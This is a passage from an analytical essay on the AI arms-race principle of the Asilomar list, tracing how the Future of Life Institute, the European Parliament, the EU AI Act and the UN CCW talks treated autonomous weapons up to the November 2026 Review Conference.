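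In its own principle on autonomy, the panel wrote that people must remain free to decide "whether, when and how to delegate" tasks to autonomous technologies, which is close to the wording of Asilomar Principle 16. The panel knew the Asilomar list, so borrowing is plausible, but it did not credit the phrase to Asilomar, and the idea is common in AI ethics. If any single Asilomar principle influenced the statement, it was more likely Principle 16 than Principle 18.

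The panel also worried that certain regions, disciplines or industry actors might dominate the debate. That description fits the Asilomar list, which mostly American and European attendees approved at an invitation-only conference, although the panel did not direct its concern at Asilomar.

### FLI's comments to the Commission

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper setting out plans for regulating AI. It explicitly excluded the development and use of AI for military purposes from its scope. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent a long reply, *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”*, which cites a UN document from June 2020. Jones published FLI's position on autonomous weapons that same month.

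FLI introduced itself to the Commission as an organiser of "one of the earliest and most influential" sets of AI principles, and a footnote gives the number of people who signed the Asilomar list. The comments make no other use of the list and quote none of its 23 principles. None of FLI's ten recommendations concerned weapons. Several concerned products that keep learning after sale, such as a cleaning robot that adapts to its owner's office. FLI wanted regulators to reassess such products periodically and manufacturers to monitor them. It also wanted companies to disclose conflicts of interest, for example when a restaurant pays for a navigation app to route drivers past it.

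FLI's discussion of risk levels was the closest it came to the subject of its weapons campaign. The Commission had proposed separating high-risk uses from all others. FLI preferred more levels and pointed to a German proposal with five, the highest of which would allow a complete ban. FLI suggested that a lack of human control might one day justify such a ban. It did not mention autonomous weapons, which would have been an obvious example.

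The White Paper's scope most likely explains why FLI's comments made no recommendation on weapons. Such a recommendation would have been easy to dismiss as irrelevant, and FLI had other forums for it. The comments show how FLI used the Asilomar principles in Brussels, where they helped establish its standing on civilian regulation. The principles did not help its weapons campaign there because the process had already excluded the subject.

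### The resolution of January 2021

On 20 January 2021, the European Parliament called for a common legal framework for AI with shared definitions and ethical principles, "including for the use of AI for military purposes". The vote was 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence*, 2021).

The vote on the 2021 resolution was 53% in favour, compared with 82% in 2018. The difference does not measure a fall in support for a ban, because the 2021 resolution also covered courts, hospitals, transport and facial recognition, and a member might have opposed it over any of these.

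On weapons, Parliament asked for an EU-wide strategy and a ban on "killer robots". It also stated that lethal autonomous weapons should be used only as a last resort and be lawful only under strict human control. These positions are consistent only if the ban covers systems without meaningful human control and the conditions apply to the rest, because a government could not use a fully banned weapon even as a last resort. This reading is close to the later two-tier approach.

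Janes, a defence publisher, quoted the underlying report as saying that a human exercising "meaningful control and judgement" must always make the decision to select a target and kill. The official summary justifies the ban on grounds of law and responsibility and does not mention an arms race. Parliament also wanted defence AI to be "accountable, fair, traceable, reliable and governable". These terms closely match the five principles the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, so the wording more likely came from the Pentagon than from Asilomar.

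### Why the AI Act leaves weapons out

Three months later the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021, when the draft already contained this exclusion. The final law, adopted in 2024, has a broader exclusion. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company.

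Recital 24, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state and has separate rules for defence policy. The recital also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI systems used with lethal force.

Because of the word "exclusively", the Act does not apply to vehicle-recognition software that a company sells only to an army for targeting. It does apply if the company also markets the software to cities for traffic control, or if the army lends its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement. The Act can therefore cover some of the domestic policing that Principle 18 leaves out. But its list of banned practices includes social scoring and not weapons, and a government might describe a police operation as a matter of national security.

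The Act leaves military systems to national rules and international humanitarian law. Each member state decides what its forces may buy and how they may use it. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and states that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons. None of these rules forbids an arms race, so a state could comply with all of them while building as many autonomous weapons as it could afford.

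One argument against the exclusion is that the software in autonomous weapons is not very different from that in civilian systems, as the European Group on Ethics observed in 2018. Yet the Act requires testing and documentation for a program that screens job applicants but sets no requirements for one that selects people to attack. The EU also left autonomous weapons to international law, although international talks had produced no binding rule specific to them when it adopted the Act in 2024. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty also excludes national defence.

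Supporters of the exclusion can answer that the Act is mainly product law. Its procedures check whether a product is safe and respects fundamental rights, but weapons are designed to injure people. Member states would also have resisted giving the EU authority over their arsenals, which might have delayed or blocked the whole law. A rule that applied only in the EU would restrain 27 countries and leave Russia, China and the United States free to arm, as the EPP had warned.

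These are good reasons for keeping weapons out of this law, but weaker ones for having no European rules at all. The Defence Fund's restriction shows that the EU can set conditions without taking over national defence. The EU could attach the same condition to other defence funding, or governments could adopt the common position that Parliament requested in 2018.

### Rearmament

By 2025 European governments had a competing aim, which was to rearm in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection. *Implementation of the common security and defence policy*, a European Parliament resolution of 21 January 2026, cites an estimate that EU defence spending would reach a record €381 billion in 2025, more than 10% above the previous year. The Defence Fund began with about €8 billion for the seven years to 2027, so its restriction on autonomous weapons applies to well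 under 1% of EU defence spending.

After a joint defence white paper of March 2025 listed drones and artificial intelligence among Europe's priorities, the European Parliament adopted a resolution, by 395 votes to 197 with 70 abstentions, that called their development critical. Parliament urged industry to increase production as fast as possible. It also regretted the weakening of arms control and asked for redoubled efforts to reverse it, particularly on weapons of mass destruction.

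The next day the European Parliament adopted a resolution on drone warfare by 483 to 68, with 76 abstentions. According to Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare*, members considered that the spread of precision-strike weapons had permanently changed the battlefield. HowTheyVote.eu's *Drones and new systems of warfare* shows that all 170 EPP members who voted were in favour. Among the Greens, who had started the 2018 resolution, 35 voted for, one voted against and 13 abstained. Most of the opposition on the left came from the Left group, which cast 34 votes against.

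A vote for drones does not reverse the 2018 position, since a drone with a human pilot is not a lethal autonomous weapon. But jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives an army a reason to let the drone finish the attack alone. A government that builds many piloted drones therefore acquires both the hardware for autonomous weapons and a motive to convert it.

In 2020 Scharre proposed military spending above the normal level of modernisation as the test for an arms race. That test now seems easier to meet in Europe than it was then, but the figures cover all defence spending and do not show how much goes to autonomous weapons. Weld's point about blame also applies, because European governments regard their rearmament as a response to Russia's.

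In June 2026, members of the European Parliament backed a draft law to speed up low-cost military innovation (European Parliament, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme*, 2026). On 28 September, Parliament's external policy department published a study of the risks that military AI poses to human control, accountability and human rights. Πιτσιλλούδης (2026), in *Κινδύνους για τα ανθρώπινα δικαιώματα από τη χρήση ΤΝ σε στρατιωτικά συστήματα*, reported for the Cyprus News Agency that the study proposed stronger EU oversight of military AI, which the AI Act had left to governments.

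On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in European institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that members also asked for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that affect global security. The article mentions neither autonomous weapons nor Asilomar. The nuclear model does offer a precedent for Principle 18, because Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. The treaty has been in force since 1970, and the five nuclear powers it recognises still have nuclear weapons.

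## Use in the UN treaty talks, 2020 to 2026

The EU left autonomous weapons to international law, and during the same years FLI tried to get that law written. In June 2020, FLI doubted that the CCW would produce a treaty, but it kept working with the UN inside and outside the CCW.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with civilian technology policy. In 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, and FLI became a "co-champion" of the roadmap's recommendation on AI. According to its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022*, FLI hosted a consultation on AI and peace that September. The consultation pointed to a need for wider participation, more engagement with companies, and a move "beyond guiding principles". That phrase applies equally well to the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW's parties had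 adopted in 2019 and to FLI's own Asilomar principles.

In 2021 FLI took part in the sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts and in the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, where the parties agreed only to continue discussions. FLI also addressed an intergovernmental conference on human control at the invitation of Austria's foreign minister. It did not mention Asilomar in its summary of this work.

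The principles reappeared in March 2023, when the UN was collecting ideas for an agreement on digital technology. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), FLI introduced itself as the creator of "one of the earliest sets of AI governance tools", meaning the Asilomar principles. It cited them as an example of "soft law", which governments cannot directly enforce. Its example of "hard law" was a treaty on autonomous weapons, which it preferred to voluntary guidelines. The submission's passage on these weapons does not quote Principle 18.

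FLI also complained that 67 UN members did not belong to the CCW, and that the convention's remit restricted discussion of police use, automated escalation and "arms race dynamics", the subject of Principle 18. The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, so its delegates mainly ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or strikes civilians indiscriminately. A weapon can do either even if no other country is competing to build one, so a warning about an arms race fits awkwardly into the main forum for discussing these weapons.

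In December 2023 the General Assembly asked Guterres to gather views on the subject. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) includes a submission from FLI dated 23 May 2024, in which FLI calls itself "best known for developing the Asilomar AI principles". The submission lists the dangers of accidental escalation, a lower threshold for war, weapons in the wrong hands, swarms used for mass killing, targeted killings and a higher risk of nuclear war. It does not quote any of the principles or warn of an arms race. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, does list the risk of an arms race in its submission to the same report.

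The Future of Life Institute quoted Principle 18 in full in its January 2017 account of the conference and said there that the principles "serve to guide our work on AI". In its 2023 and 2024 UN submissions, it used the principles mainly to show its credentials.

### The two-tier approach

By 2023 FLI supported a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. On its page *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, FLI wants to ban weapons that target people, that are highly unpredictable, or that operate beyond meaningful human control. Its 2024 submission to the UN describes rules for all the others:

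- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- Their users must limit where, when and for how long they operate, and keep them away from concentrations of civilians.
- Their users must limit the number of attacks each weapon can make.
- A person must be able to supervise the weapon and, as far as feasible, intervene or switch it off in time.

A drone that hunts for people who match a description would be illegal under this scheme, however well it worked. A drone that searches for enemy radars could be legal if its behaviour was predictable and its operators confined it to a small area for a short time. The same drone would break the rules if it were released for a week over a region that includes towns.

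FLI says that it follows the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the two positions are very close. The Red Cross also wants to prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, and to limit the others by target, place, time and scale. FLI's own documents differ slightly on what to ban. Its UN submission lists unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons, and treats meaningful human control as the aim of the rules for the rest. Its guide for diplomats (Future of Life Institute, 2024) instead gives two examples of what a treaty would prohibit, weapons without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The guide's wording would probably ban a predictable anti-tank weapon that nobody can recall, while the submission's wording might allow it within strict limits.

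The two-tier approach mostly preserves the substance of the ban FLI demanded in 2020. FLI then defined autonomous weapons as systems without meaningful human control, and it still wants to ban those. It made an exception for missile defences. The Red Cross's definition is wider and has no such exception, so some of these defences could fall into the regulated tier. Several governments object to this and told the UN that such systems had operated "for decades without legal controversy".

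Governments also disagree over terms. Some want to drop the word "lethal", because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. FLI argues in its guide for diplomats that negotiations need not wait for an agreed definition, since states began negotiating the treaty on cluster munitions before they had one. This is reasonable for starting talks, but a ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control cannot work until the parties agree on what that control requires.

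Tegmark still calls for a ban on the upper tier. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War, and Tegmark praised the refusal in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026). He added that a company's internal policy was not enough and that fully autonomous weapons "should be prohibited by the US and globally". He cited dignity, escalation and proliferation as reasons but did not mention Asilomar.

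The two-tier approach would stop lawful competition in anti-personnel weapons, but it sets no limit on how many regulated weapons a state may own. Two rivals could obey every rule and still race to build anti-tank drones.

### Whether a race is under way

Walsh thought in 2017 that a race had already begun, and cited American experiments with drone swarms he had seen on television. But in 2020 Scharre said that almost nobody was building the weapons. He extended the argument to military AI as a whole in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He still thought the competition was dangerous, because rivals might field systems before testing them properly. That concern is closer to Principle 5 than to Principle 18. Heather Roff, who had attended the Asilomar conference, had also argued in 2019 that the AI "arms race" is not an arms race.

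Reports from 2026 conflict on whether armies already use lethal autonomous weapons. FLI states on its page that they "have now been used on the battlefield". AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned only that such weapons could soon be used in conflicts. An Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places, but not on a large scale. Some of the disagreement arises because there is no agreed definition of these weapons. For example, observers disagree on whether a drone is autonomous if its pilot chooses the target and it then steers itself through the final seconds.

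Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR in November that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even make, including for individuals and criminal groups. This supports the 2015 letter's forecast that the weapons would spread, but it isn't evidence of an arms race, because a criminal group that buys a drone isn't responding to a rival's build-up. NPR also cited a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. People still control those drones, so the figure reflects the growth of drone warfare rather than of autonomy.

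*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. The command is the clearest sign of a large military programme, but it is evidence of priority, not of the unusual spending that Scharre's test requires.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, argued in the UN's 2024 report that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had increased both interest in autonomous functions and the use of them, and that a worsening security environment produces technological competition. If so, states are at least partly reacting to each other.

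Scharre's remark that nobody is building lethal autonomous weapons is now out of date, but there is clearer evidence of a race in drones and military AI than of a race in the weapons themselves. That distinction may not last, since an army could make its piloted drones autonomous through a software update. Outsiders would see no new factories or unusual orders, so the lack of a visible build-up is only weak evidence that states are holding back.

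### The run-up to the Review Conference

In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. By FLI's count, the number of countries supporting a treaty grew from over 80 in March 2023 to over 115 in May 2024, and Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 120 a year later. Many of these countries do not belong to the CCW, so the totals overstate support among the states that would make the decision.

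The Group of Governmental Experts ended its work in early September 2026 by agreeing a report with a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the Group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed Russia and the United States for weakening it. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

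FLI then helped to pressure governments by cosponsoring a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (28 September 2026) reports that ministers and UN officials there called on states to start negotiating a binding instrument at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. FLI was again relying on the CCW, which it had doubted in 2020.

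Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an expert group negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft to that year's annual meeting (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Their proposal left it to the negotiators to decide what to prohibit. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

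### The decision of 21 November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres asked the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the delegates negotiated informally. Russia also kept out observers, including the EU. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

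A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how the text then changed:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
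| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties adopted the last version before dawn. The experts have two years to draw up an instrument under international humanitarian law and will report back in 2028. The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding.

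The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. The loss of the word "protocol" is more serious, because an "instrument" could be only a declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines.

Under the consensus rule, supporters of binding rules had to choose between a weak text and none. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, puts their number at around 100 countries, more than three quarters of the CCW's 128 parties, but they could not outvote Russia. According to Stanciuc, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Opponents had less reason to compromise, since a failed conference would also have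 left them free of new rules.

Two EU diplomats said that, like Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel opposed binding rules. France and Germany had both joined the October call for a strict mandate, but France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

Opponents mainly argue that existing law is enough. The US government largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. The UN's 2024 report, which does not attribute views to particular governments, records a claim that a focus on meaningful human control is "not useful" and that no single standard would be appropriate. That claim resembles the Pentagon's policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The report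 also records the view that humanitarian concerns alone do not justify restricting a type of weapon. Russia's delegates in Geneva gave a procedural reason, reportedly saying that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

The argument from existing law has some merit because that law already applies to autonomous weapons. But it does not specify how much human control an attack requires or restrain a build-up. The Associated Press gave a simpler motive, that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the weapons. In the two-state game set out earlier, both sides would gain from an enforceable agreement. States that resist even negotiating one either doubt that anyone could enforce it or expect to do well in a race.

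People judged the outcome differently depending on what they compared it with. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might view the outcome less favourably. The Guardian reported that the talks on a binding treaty had collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

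The conference failed to achieve the seven states' plan, but it made a small advance on the Group's previous mandate. In 2023 the parties had told the Group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and now they have asked for the instrument itself, with a deadline. Russia and the United States can still block its adoption in 2028, or agree to it only if it is non-binding.

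Løvold concludes that states serious about the subject must now negotiate outside the CCW. In the UN's 2024 report, several Latin American groups had already called the CCW's consensus rule a veto in disguise and asked for talks in the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy disagreed, because it thought a parallel process was unlikely to produce a ban that all the major states would ratify.

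Governments have negotiated outside the CCW before, and obtained outright bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters of this route hope that stigma will restrain even states that don't join, but stigma can weaken when states feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty.
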